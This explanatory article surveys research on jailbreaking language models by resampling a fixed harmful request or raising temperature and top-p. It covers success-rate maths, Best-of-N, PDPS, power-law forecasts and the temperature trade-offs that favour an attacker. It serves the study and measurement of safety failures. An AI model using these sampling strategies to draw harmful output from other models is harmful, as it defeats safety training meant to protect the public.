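# Attacks on language models that vary the sampled responses instead of the prompt

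## What does it mean to attack the variety of answers rather than the prompt?

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or with making a weapon. A jailbreak is a method that gets a harmful answer out of such a model anyway. Most published jailbreaks use adversarial prompting, in which the attacker rewrites the request, wraps it in a story, or adds a string of odd characters until the model complies. In a response-diversity attack, the attacker keeps the wording fixed but sends the request many times, or changes settings to make the answers more varied, and looks for an unsafe answer among the refusals.

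This can work because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and each reply is one draw from it.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything written so far. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

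$$P(y \mid q) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Each token becomes context for the tokens after it, so an early choice affects the rest of the answer. An answer that opens like a refusal usually continues as one.

Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. However, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that answers from commercial interfaces still vary a little under this rule, because of rounding errors and the way providers spread the computation over many machines.

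Other rules draw the token at random, and here temperature comes in. The temperature $t$ divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. As $t$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Suppose a model can start its reply to a harmful request with only three tokens. "I" and "Sorry" lead into refusals, and "Here" leads into compliance. Their logits, invented for this example, are 4, 2 and 0 respectively.

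| First token | Logit | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 4 | 98.2% | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| "Sorry" | 2 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| "Here" | 0 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 9.0% |

Temperature doesn't change the ranking, so greedy decoding picks "I" in every column. With random sampling, "Here" comes up about once in 3,000 answers at temperature 0.5, once in 63 at temperature 1, and once in 11 at temperature 2.

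Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, cuts the list of candidate tokens instead of reshaping their probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defined the method, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets all other probabilities to zero, and rescales those that remain. In the example, at temperature 1 and with $p = 0.9$, "I" alone falls short of 90%, but "I" and "Sorry" together reach 98.4%. The cut removes "Here", and rescaling raises the two refusals to 88.1% and 11.9%. An attacker would then never see the compliant opening, however many times they asked. Setting $p = 1$ removes no tokens. Temperature can also change which tokens are cut. With $p = 0.95$, "Here" is removed at temperature 1 but stays if the temperature is raised to 2 before the cut.

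Holtzman and colleagues wanted to improve the quality of generated text, not its safety. Working with GPT-2, a model from 2019, they found that unrestricted sampling drifted into gibberish. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that were each improbable but had too much probability combined. This tail is easy to confuse with the unsafe tail, which consists of improbable *answers* rather than tokens. An unsafe answer can be fluent, with an unlikely opening followed by hundreds of tokens that are ordinary given that opening.

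### Refusal training, judges and success rates

Developers teach refusal mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations in which the reply to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers, and training raises the probability of answers like those they preferred. Both methods move probability from unsafe answers to safe ones. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, argue that this usually suppresses unsafe answers rather than removing them. After training, the total probability of unsafe answers is far lower than that of safe answers, but not zero.

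To find out how much is left, researchers need a judge, usually another language model or a purpose-built classifier, to read thousands of answers and mark the harmful ones. Hajra and colleagues used a classifier that comes with the HarmBench test set. Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o with a grading prompt, then checked every flagged answer by hand.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put the measurement in a form that suits repeated draws. A judge $h$ gives each answer a harm score between 0 and 1. For request $i$, the attacker collects answers $y_{i1}, \dots, y_{iK}$, and the attack succeeds if

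$$\max_k \, h(y_{ik}) > \tau,$$

with the threshold $\tau$ at 0.5 in their experiments. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test requests for which this holds.

Because the score takes the maximum over the sampled answers, one harmful answer among fifty counts as much as fifty out of fifty. An ASR therefore means little without the number of draws. Hajra and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to 100 requests from one test set. With the same model and requests throughout, the ASR was 49% with 16 draws per request, 75% with 64, and 98% with 1,024.

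The ASR with $N$ draws also goes by the name coverage at $N$. Per-draw success, the share of individual answers that the judge marks as harmful, can look entirely different. Imagine ten requests with 100 answers each, and exactly one harmful answer per request. Per-draw success is 1%; coverage at 100 is 100%. An ordinary user who asks once runs into the small number, and a patient attacker gets the large one. (Why coverage climbs with $N$, and how fast, depends on how the per-draw probabilities differ between requests.)

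Four collections of harmful requests recur in this literature. HarmBench has 200 "standard" behaviours, which cover chemical synthesis, cybercrime, misinformation, harassment and physical harm (Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues, 2024, *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*). AdvBench has 520, including hate speech, terrorism, fraud and other financial crime. JailbreakBench is an open benchmark of how well models withstand jailbreaks, and MaliciousInstruct is another set of malicious instructions. Researchers often use only part of a collection. Hajra and colleagues took 100 requests at random from each of the four, Beyer and colleagues took the first 100 of HarmBench, and Hughes and colleagues used 159 HarmBench requests. Two HarmBench scores may therefore come from different requests as well as different judges.

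### Searching the prompts or searching the answers

Hajra and colleagues describe the two families of attack as searches through different spaces. Input-space search looks through possible prompts. A well-known example, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), adds a suffix to the request and swaps its tokens, guided by the model's gradients, to make a compliant opening more probable. In PAIR, another example, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's earlier replies. Output-space search keeps one prompt fixed and looks through the answers to it.

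In the notation above, input-space search looks for a better $q$, while output-space search keeps $q$ fixed and collects more values of $y$. Raising the temperature or loosening top-p also counts as output-space search, because it changes the distribution of answers at the decoding step without changing the prompt. Beyer et al. and Hajra et al. both note that researchers in 2023 had already obtained harmful answers by changing decoding settings.

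Searching the answers assumes that the model still holds the dangerous knowledge and still gives it some probability. It also assumes that unsafe answers differ in meaning from refusals, so a varied batch is more likely to contain one than a batch of near-identical refusals. Hajra and colleagues build on the second assumption with their method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), which starts many partial answers and completes only a varied few.

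The assumptions can fail. If a model gives a particular unsafe answer a probability of one in a billion, the attacker won't find it in any realistic number of draws and has to change the prompt. Hajra and colleagues concede this and present searching over prompts and searching over answers as complementary. Beyer and colleagues go further and treat the two as competing uses of one computing budget, in which an attacker can use the next unit of compute to improve the prompt or to draw another answer.

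### What each attacker needs

Plain repeated sampling requires only that the attacker can send the same request many times and that the service draws its answers with some randomness. Control over the sampling settings is useful but not strictly necessary, since a service that samples by default already produces varied answers. Beyer and colleagues ran most of their experiments at a temperature of 0.7, with no top-p limit. Hajra and colleagues used temperature 1, top-p 1 and no other cutoff, which leaves the whole vocabulary available at every step. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can choose such settings freely, while an attacker using a company's interface is limited to the range the company allows.

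Some methods need access to the model's internals. GCG needs the weights to compute gradients. PDPS uses the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while generating, to measure how different two partial answers are, and uses the token probabilities as a rough measure of quality. Hajra and colleagues suggest that a separate open model could supply both when the target is closed, but they did not test this. They intend the method for developers looking for failures before release, who have full access anyway.

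PAIR and Best-of-N jailbreaking need neither gradients nor hidden states, though PAIR needs a second model to write the prompts. Best-of-N mostly takes time and a little money. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of a run with 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o at $9.

The attacker also needs a way to recognise success. One person can read 16 answers, but an attacker who draws 10,000 for each request needs an automatic judge and will inherit its mistakes. Someone who asks for technical instructions because they lack the expertise may also be unable to tell a working answer from a confident wrong one, and drawing more answers doesn't help them choose. Benchmark scores don't capture this difficulty, which matters less to a researcher who only wants to know whether the model ever complies.

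### Where the borderline cases belong

The scheme of Beyer and colleagues helps sort attacks because it describes each one by how many prompts it tries and how many answers it takes from each prompt for the final evaluation. The table gives typical values from their survey, with plain repeated sampling added for comparison.

| Attack | Prompts per request | Answers evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated sampling | 1 | $N$ from the one prompt |
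| GCG | 500 | 1, from the last prompt |
| PAIR | up to 90 | 1 from each prompt |
| Best-of-N | up to 10,000 | 1 from each prompt |

Nearly every attack in the survey samples at most one answer per prompt. The exceptions are one configuration of IRIS, which samples 50 answers from its final prompt, and one configuration of AdaptiveAttacks, which samples 100 from a single prompt. PAIR rewrites the prompt, but it also gets a new answer at every step, so part of its success may come just from having many tries.

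Best-of-N jailbreaking deliberately varies both the prompt and the sampled answers. The program alters the request at random, without optimisation, by scrambling letters, changing capitalisation or adding character noise. It then samples one answer, has a judge grade it, and repeats the process with a new alteration until an answer is judged harmful or it reaches the attempt limit. Comparisons by Hughes and colleagues suggest that the alterations account for most of the method's success. With 500 attempts per text request, Best-of-N achieved 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of resampling the unaltered request, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness in decoding, lowered the success rate of text attacks with 10,000 attempts by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. Random decoding still contributes something, since a prompt that worked once often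 fails when sent again. Because Best-of-N combines both sources of variation, its success rates can't be used as estimates for plain resampling.

The "diversity" in the title of Zhao and colleagues' paper refers to varied prompts. An attacker model writes a prompt meant to differ as much as possible from its earlier attempts. If the target refuses, the attacker model writes close variants that disguise the sensitive words, and if those also fail, it starts again from a new idea. On HarmBench, this method succeeded against Llama-2-7B for about 92% of requests, using an average of 46 calls per request across the attacker model, the judge and the target. The result concerns how widely to search for a prompt, not how much the answers to a fixed prompt vary, so the method belongs with adversarial prompting.

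The last borderline case is in the main output-space experiments. Hajra and colleagues mention in an appendix that they added a fixed random suffix to every prompt to make the answers more varied. They didn't optimise the suffix, and they used it with every sampling method, so their comparisons remain fair. But the suffix still changes the prompt, and random changes can matter, as Best-of-N shows. The absolute success rates in their paper might therefore be lower for the request alone.

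## Why does asking again eventually produce an unsafe answer?

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a particular harmful request with probability $\rho$ each time someone asks. A single answer is then safe with probability $1-\rho$. If the answers are independent of one another, the probabilities multiply, so all $N$ answers are safe with probability $(1-\rho)^N$. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is the remainder:

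$$1-(1-\rho)^N$$

Hajra and colleagues use this formula to explain why a failure that rarely shows up in one test becomes likely over many.

| $\rho$ | 16 draws | 100 draws | 1,024 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 1.0% | 9.7% |

When the chance $\rho$ that a single answer is unsafe is small, the chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in $N$ draws at first grows almost in proportion to $N$. It reaches about 63% at $N = 1/\rho$ and 95% at about $3/\rho$, or 299 draws for a $\rho$ of 1% and 2,995 for a $\rho$ of 0.1%. The chance grows only because the attacker draws more answers, since the last answer is no more likely to be unsafe than the first.

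The formula assumes independent draws and a constant $\rho$. Fresh conversations with the same model and settings come close to meeting these conditions. Greedy decoding doesn't, because it produces nearly the same answer every time. $\rho$ depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

Harmful answers usually don't open with a refusal. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of Best-of-N jailbreaking, therefore reports a separate "hazard", the chance that an answer is harmful given that it didn't open with a refusal. $\rho$ is roughly the chance that an answer doesn't open with a refusal, multiplied by this hazard. If 5% of answers don't open with a refusal and one in five of those is harmful, $\rho$ is about 1%. The product is approximate because some answers open with a refusal and comply anyway.

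### What an average hides

Because $\rho$ differs between the requests in a test set, putting its average, the per-draw success, into the formula can overstate coverage. Suppose $\rho$ is 2% for half the requests and 0 for the other half. The average is 1%, for which the formula gives 63% at 100 draws. But coverage at 100 is only 43%, because 87% of the vulnerable half would yield an unsafe answer and none of the other half would. More draws can't raise coverage above 50%.

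In a more extreme case, one request in a hundred always gets an unsafe answer and the rest never do. The average per-draw success rate is still 1%, but coverage stays at 1% however many times the attacker asks. An average of 1% is therefore compatible with any coverage between 1% and 63% after 100 draws, and coverage reaches 63% only if every request has the same $\rho$. Any spread around the average lowers coverage because the curve $1-(1-\rho)^N$ flattens as $\rho$ grows, so raising one request's $\rho$ from 0 to 1% adds more coverage than raising another's from 1% to 2%.

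This also means that an attack with a higher success rate on one attempt can fall behind another attack when both are repeated many times. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, on 159 HarmBench requests. One used a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and the other used the random letter changes of Best-of-N jailbreaking. The suffix attack succeeded more often with a single attempt, but the random changes overtook it at 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes. This is presumably because the suffixes worked often on some requests and hardly ever on others.

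### How coverage rose in practice

Hajra and colleagues tested how the number of draws, $N$, affects the ASR on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 100 requests from each of the four test sets. The ASR rose with $N$ on all four. They later tested other open models in the same way, and the table gives the ASR for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the other models.

| Model | Test set | 16 draws | 64 draws | 1,024 draws |
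|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | 49% | 75% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | JailbreakBench | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MaliciousInstruct | 82% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | AdvBench | 26% | 60% | 99% |
| Llama-2-13B | AdvBench | 29% | 67% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | AdvBench | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | AdvBench | not reported | 15% | 56% |

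Coverage is expected to rise with more samples, because adding answers to a batch can't turn a success into a failure. It can only grow or stay the same. A judge that occasionally mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one would also produce a rising curve. The informative part is how high coverage gets and how fast it rises.

The rate at which ASR rises with more draws shows that $\rho$ varies widely between requests. If all 100 AdvBench requests had the same $\rho$ for Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR of 49% at 16 draws would imply a $\rho$ of 4.1% and an ASR of 93% at 64 draws. The measured ASR at 64 draws was only 75%, because the easier requests had already produced unsafe answers and the remaining ones were harder than average.

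### From exponential curves to a power law

For a single request, the chance that every draw fails shrinks exponentially, because each further draw multiplies it by the same factor $1-\rho$. The total over many requests often shrinks much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to explain this. They started from two earlier findings, one on models that solve maths problems with repeated attempts and one from the Best-of-N jailbreaking data of Hughes and colleagues. In both cases the success rate, averaged over the test set, followed a power law:

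$$-\log(\text{ASR}_N) \approx a N^{-b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the type of attack. Once the ASR is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that haven't yet yielded a harmful answer. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in draws divides this share by the same factor. If $b = 0.5$, for instance, the share falls to about a third of its previous value.

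The simplest way to see how exponential curves can add up to a power law is to spread $\rho$ evenly between 0 and 1. The unbroken share after $N$ draws is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-\rho)^N \, d\rho = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

A tenth of the requests have still produced no unsafe answer after 9 draws, a hundredth after 99 and a thousandth after 999. This is a power law with $b = 1$, even though the chance that any individual request has produced no unsafe answer falls exponentially with the number of draws.

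Other distributions work similarly. After $N$ draws, most requests with a $\rho$ well above $1/N$ have yielded an unsafe answer, and most with a $\rho$ well below $1/N$ haven't. The share of requests still unbroken is therefore roughly the share whose $\rho$ is below $1/N$. If that share is proportional to $(1/N)^b$, the unbroken share falls as a power law in $N$ with exponent $b$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this power law appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of $\rho$ close to zero is proportional to $\rho^{\,b-1}$.

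They then checked this against records of how often 159 HarmBench requests succeeded on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini versions from 2024 or earlier, and on Llama 3 8B. The curve for each request was exponential, as expected. The distribution of $\rho$ for the commercial models had the long tail towards zero that the theorem requires. Llama 3 8B had no such tail, as every request succeeded within the attempt limit, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

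Each of these attempts altered the prompt and sampled a new answer, so $\rho$ here is the chance that a random alteration and a random answer together succeed. The mathematics also applies to plain resampling, but the exponents don't carry over. The power law is also not a general fact about refusal training. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two mundane reasons why it appears so often: people design test sets with a spread of difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to data with a striking pattern.

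The theorem also assumes that no group of requests has a $\rho$ of exactly 0. If 20% of requests did, coverage would level off at 80%, but well before it leveled off, the curve might look just like a slow power law.

### Estimating coverage from stored answers

Suppose researchers have stored $M$ answers to a request, of which the judge marked $k$ as harmful, and want to know the success rate with a smaller number of draws $N$. They could take the first $N$ answers and see whether one is harmful, but that wastes the rest. Plugging the measured rate $k/M$ into the formula uses everything but gives results that are too low on average. There is an exact alternative, which Feng and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code:

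$$1 - \frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick $N$ answers from the $M$ stored ones, and the numerator counts the picks that contain no harmful answer, so the fraction is the probability that a random batch of $N$ stored answers is entirely safe. With 100 stored answers, 2 of them harmful, and $N = 50$, the fraction is $(50 \times 49)/(100 \times 99)$, or 24.7%, and the estimate is one minus the fraction, or 75.3%. Substituting a $\rho$ of 2% into $1 - (1 - \rho)^N$ would instead give 63.6%. The coverage at $N$ is the average of the estimate over all requests.

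The estimate is right on average only if the answers are independent draws under unchanged settings and the judge labels them correctly. It also requires $N \le M$, so 100 stored answers can't give an estimate for 1,000 attempts. If none of a request's stored answers is harmful, the estimate is zero at every $N$, which is sensible but doesn't prove that $\rho$ is zero.

### Forecasting beyond the draws already made

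Predicting the results of 1,000 draws from the results of 100 requires an assumption about the requests that haven't yet produced an unsafe answer. The plug-in formula assumes they never will. But a request with a $\rho$ of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no unsafe answers in 100 draws and less than a 1% chance of producing none in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues assume that $\rho$ follows a Beta distribution across requests. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, of which $\alpha$ governs the behaviour near zero. They choose the parameters that make the observed success counts most probable, so that a count of zero doesn't force $\rho$ to be zero. For large $N$, the unbroken share then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, and they forecast from a measured success rate at $n$ draws:

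$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 draws and $\alpha$ is 0.5, about 9.5% should be unbroken after 1,000. A small $\alpha$ means slow progress for the attacker. (At one point the paper claims the opposite, which contradicts its own formula.)

The tests used HarmBench with three prompt-based attacks, two target models and two judges. Based on 100 attempts per request, the method's forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in formula. The largest average error among the twelve combinations was 6 points. The method can also work in reverse, estimating how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one case it estimated 466 attempts for a 95% success rate, and the true number was 484.

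That accuracy is impressive, but in all twelve combinations the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was at least 72%. The tests don't show how well the method works when most requests still haven't produced an unsafe answer by then. A Beta distribution also gives no probability to a request having exactly zero chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase, whether or not the attack's real success rate would.

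*Depth, Not Breadth* reports a case in which this kind of model fit poorly. Some requests produced an unsafe answer on nearly every draw, others only rarely, and a large share never did in 100 draws. Even with extra probability at zero added to the Beta distribution, the fitted model didn't reproduce a success rate that the experiment had already measured. The paper draws no conclusion about what would happen beyond 100 draws. Its fitting procedure differed from that of Feng and colleagues, so it doesn't overturn their results, but it shows that a good fit isn't guaranteed.

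Hajra and colleagues' figures for Llama-2-7B give another reason to be careful about extrapolating from few draws. The ASR on AdvBench rose from 9% at 16 draws to 18% at 64. A power law fitted to the share of requests still unbroken at those two points predicts an ASR of 33% at 1,024 draws, but the measured ASR was 73%. Many of the requests probably had a per-draw chance of an unsafe answer, $\rho$, of around one in a thousand, so they would rarely produce one in 64 draws but often would in 1,024.

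Schaeffer and colleagues count the requests whose $\rho$ is too small for the sample to measure, then fit a distribution that puts the same share of requests in that range. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, this method estimated it with about a tenth of the relative error of a straight line fitted to the success curve. They did not run the same test on real jailbreaks.

A company that is about to release a model faces a related question, because many people will send it many different requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied this case. For requests with different probabilities $\rho_i$, each asked once, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is

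$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\rho_i),$$

which can be high even if no single $\rho_i$ is. Much of the risk often comes from the few most effective requests, so they forecast the highest $\rho$ among 10,000 to 90,000 requests from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The requests, all written by a language model, sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the targets were two Claude models and their versions before refusal training.

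The method takes the ten highest probabilities in the sample, transforms them so that the extreme end should lie on a straight line, and extends the line to forecast the maximum. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true maximum in 72% of cases, but the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale. It also underestimated the maximum, which is the more dangerous error for a developer, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

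In these main tests, $\rho$ was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, computed directly from the token probabilities. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues estimated $\rho$ by drawing 100 to 500 answers per request and checking each for a telltale keyword. The average logarithmic error was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Both tests assume that future requests resemble those in the sample, but an attacker who adapts to the model has good reason to choose requests that don't.

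### Suppressed or eliminated?

Hajra and colleagues claim that safety training suppresses unsafe behaviour without eliminating it. Taken literally, this is true of any model sampled without a cutoff. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so even a model that in practice always refuses has some chance of giving an unsafe answer. Only a cutoff such as top-p, or the rounding of extremely small numbers, can make a probability exactly zero. The claim is more interesting if it means that $\rho$ is still large enough for an attacker to get an unsafe answer by sampling repeatedly.

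For Qwen2.5-7B, there is strong evidence that $\rho$ stays above zero after training. The attacker found a harmful answer to nearly all 400 requests within 1,024 draws, and a single harmful answer, if judged correctly, proves that $\rho$ is above zero for that request and those settings. The experiment can't show how much the training reduced $\rho$, because it sampled only the finished model. Where $\rho$ is now 1%, training may have lowered it from 90%, or may have barely changed it.

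Requests that never produce a harmful answer are harder to interpret. With Qwen3-32B, 44 of the 100 AdvBench requests produced none in 1,024 draws. For any one such request, chosen in advance, this result rules out a per-draw probability $\rho$ above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A request with a $\rho$ of 0.1% would still have a 36% chance of producing no harmful answer in that many draws, so the result can't distinguish it from a request with a $\rho$ of one in a billion. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million draws without a harmful answer.

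Jones and colleagues avoided some of this work by computing token probabilities directly. One pass through the model gives the probability of a chosen harmful sentence, however small. But the same information can be worded in many other ways, so the result is only a lower limit on $\rho$. A tiny value can't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or would just phrase it differently, and neither can any number of failed samples. Finding out whether further training can make $\rho$ too small for an attacker to exploit requires measurements before and after the training.

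## When does more randomness in sampling help the attacker?

In the earlier example of a model with three possible opening tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 made the compliant opening "Here" nearly six times as likely. But a detailed harmful answer is hundreds of tokens long, and the higher temperature affects all of them. The extra randomness helps the attacker if it gets the model past its refusal and the rest of the answer is still coherent.

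### What flattening does to a whole answer

Suppose the model has to choose between two tokens, one of which has probability $p$. Dividing the logits by the temperature $t$ raises the odds to the power $1/t$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;\longrightarrow\; \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/t}$$

When the model chooses between two possible tokens, a temperature of $t = 2$ moves their probabilities closer to an even split. For example, a probability of 1% rises to 9%, and a probability of 90% falls to 75%. This helps the attacker as long as the model is likely to refuse. After a compliant opening, it hurts the attacker, because the likely tokens are now the ones that keep the answer fluent and accurate.

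The damage grows with the length of the answer. Suppose the answer in the three-token example needs 300 more tokens after the opening. At each step, one token is sensible and 10,000 are nonsense. The nonsense tokens are equally improbable, with a combined probability of 0.1% at temperature 1, and sampling even one of them ruins the answer.

| Temperature | Compliant opening | Nonsense at each step | 300 tokens without nonsense | Coherent harmful answer |
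|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | under 0.001% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 0.62% | 0.002% | 99.5% | 0.62% |
| 1.0 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 74% | 1.2% |
| 1.1 | 2.2% | 0.43% | 27% | 0.61% |
| 1.2 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.04% |

The peak at 1.0 follows from the invented numbers, and real text can recover from an odd word. But the reason for the steep fall also applies to real models. Each nonsense token has a negligible probability, yet there are so many that their total probability rises quickly with the temperature, and none of the answer's 300 tokens can be one of them. For the same reason, a lower temperature is better for an attacker who needs a longer answer.

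Top-p sampling excludes nonsense tokens, but it can also exclude the opening tokens of a compliant response, and raising $p$ brings both back. Loosening top-p threatens coherence less than raising the temperature does. At temperature 1, even the loosest setting, $p = 1$, only restores the model's own distribution, while a higher temperature can make the distribution much flatter than the one the model learned.

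### Sweeps on two models

Hajra and colleagues tested temperature and top-p on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, drawing 64 answers to each request. They raised each setting while holding the other at 1, and in both sweeps the attack success rate rose steadily on all four test sets. They conclude that the unsafe answers lie in the tail of the distribution, and that an attacker can reach them by any method that covers more of the tail.

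Beyer and colleagues found a different curve when they tested Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each request unaltered, sampled 1,000 answers, and tried temperatures up to 2.0. The attack success rate (ASR) peaked near a temperature of 1.0, then dropped sharply as the answers became incoherent. At low temperatures, the model repeated itself more and kept giving rigid refusals.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The top-p sweep on Qwen ended at temperature 1 with no cutoff, which is close to the best setting for Llama, and the Llama curve also rises up to that point. The two models could differ only at temperatures above 1, and a curve that rises throughout the range tested can still fall beyond it. Hajra and colleagues warn that an excessively high temperature can make answers meaningless. Their finding supports the claim that less cautious settings expose more failures, but it doesn't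 support raising the temperature without limit.

The position of the peak probably depends on the model and the other sampling settings. Beyer and colleagues did not cut off low-probability tokens, so high temperatures could introduce nonsense tokens. They suggest that future work try nucleus sampling and min-p, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. Such a cutoff might let an attacker raise the temperature further before the text breaks down. They did test another way around the trade-off, which is to search for a prompt that makes only the first token more random.

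The choice of judge can also hide the coherence limit. A simple judge that looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" will count gibberish as a success because it contains no such phrases. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge of this kind and GPT-4 with human labels on 100 answers. The phrase-matching judge wrongly flagged 53.2% of the answers that people considered safe, while GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8%. The paper didn't test whether the gap widens at high temperatures, but an ASR that keeps rising under a phrase-matching judge would be weak evidence that the answers are harmful.

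### One draw or a thousand

The best temperature also depends on how many answers the attacker draws. Beyer and colleagues sent the first 100 HarmBench requests to four models at three temperatures. The table shows the ASR for the two models without an added defence, with only a one-draw figure for temperature 0.

| Model | Temperature | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
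| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 16% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 8% | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.7 | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 does best with one draw. Temperature 1.0 overtakes 0.7 between 10 and 100 draws and leads it by 10 points after 1,000. On Gemma, 0.7 is also ahead of 1.0 at 10 draws and behind it at 100.

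One would expect a crossover like this when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that at a low temperature 10 requests out of 100 get a harmful answer 99% of the time, and the other 90 get one 0.01% of the time. A higher temperature moves both rates towards the middle, to 80% and 0.1%. With one draw, the ASR falls from 9.9% to 8.1%, because almost all the successes come from the 10 easy requests, which now succeed less often. With 1,000 draws, the easy requests succeed at either temperature, so the difference comes from the hard ones, and the ASR rises from 19% to 67%.

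The size of the measured effects is less certain than their direction. The one-draw advantage of temperature 0 on Llama 3.1 8B is a difference of four requests. Across all their experiments, including those with adversarial prompts, Beyer and colleagues found an average success rate of 16.43% for greedy answers and 14.07% for individual sampled answers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.063$). At 1,000 draws the gap between temperatures is ten requests, but the paper elsewhere gives an attack success rate of 65% for plain sampling with the same model and number of draws, which suggests these figures can shift by several points.

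Beyer and colleagues recorded the highest harm score among the answers to each request. The average of these scores was higher at temperature 1.0 than at 0.7 for all four models, both with 100 draws and with 1,000. The effect was small for the two models with added defences. Their attack success rate never rose above 13%, and for one of them it was 9% at both temperatures after 1,000 draws. A higher temperature seems to help the attacker little when unsafe answers are rare to begin with.

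### When the prompt has already done the work

These results suggest that randomness matters most when the attacker keeps the best of many draws and the prompt doesn't already make compliance very likely. The second condition follows from the odds formula. If an adversarial prompt has raised the chance of compliance to 90%, more randomness can add little, and flattening the distribution could even make refusals more likely. Studies that combine adversarial prompts with different temperatures test this condition.

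In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) sent 989 prompts about financial misconduct to nine open models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. They evaluated one answer to each prompt and counted it as harmful if at least two of three judge models considered it harmful. The system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) already pushed the models to comply by telling them to act as an expert on financial crime who explains methods without moral judgement. At temperature 0, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 53.3% and 91.7%.

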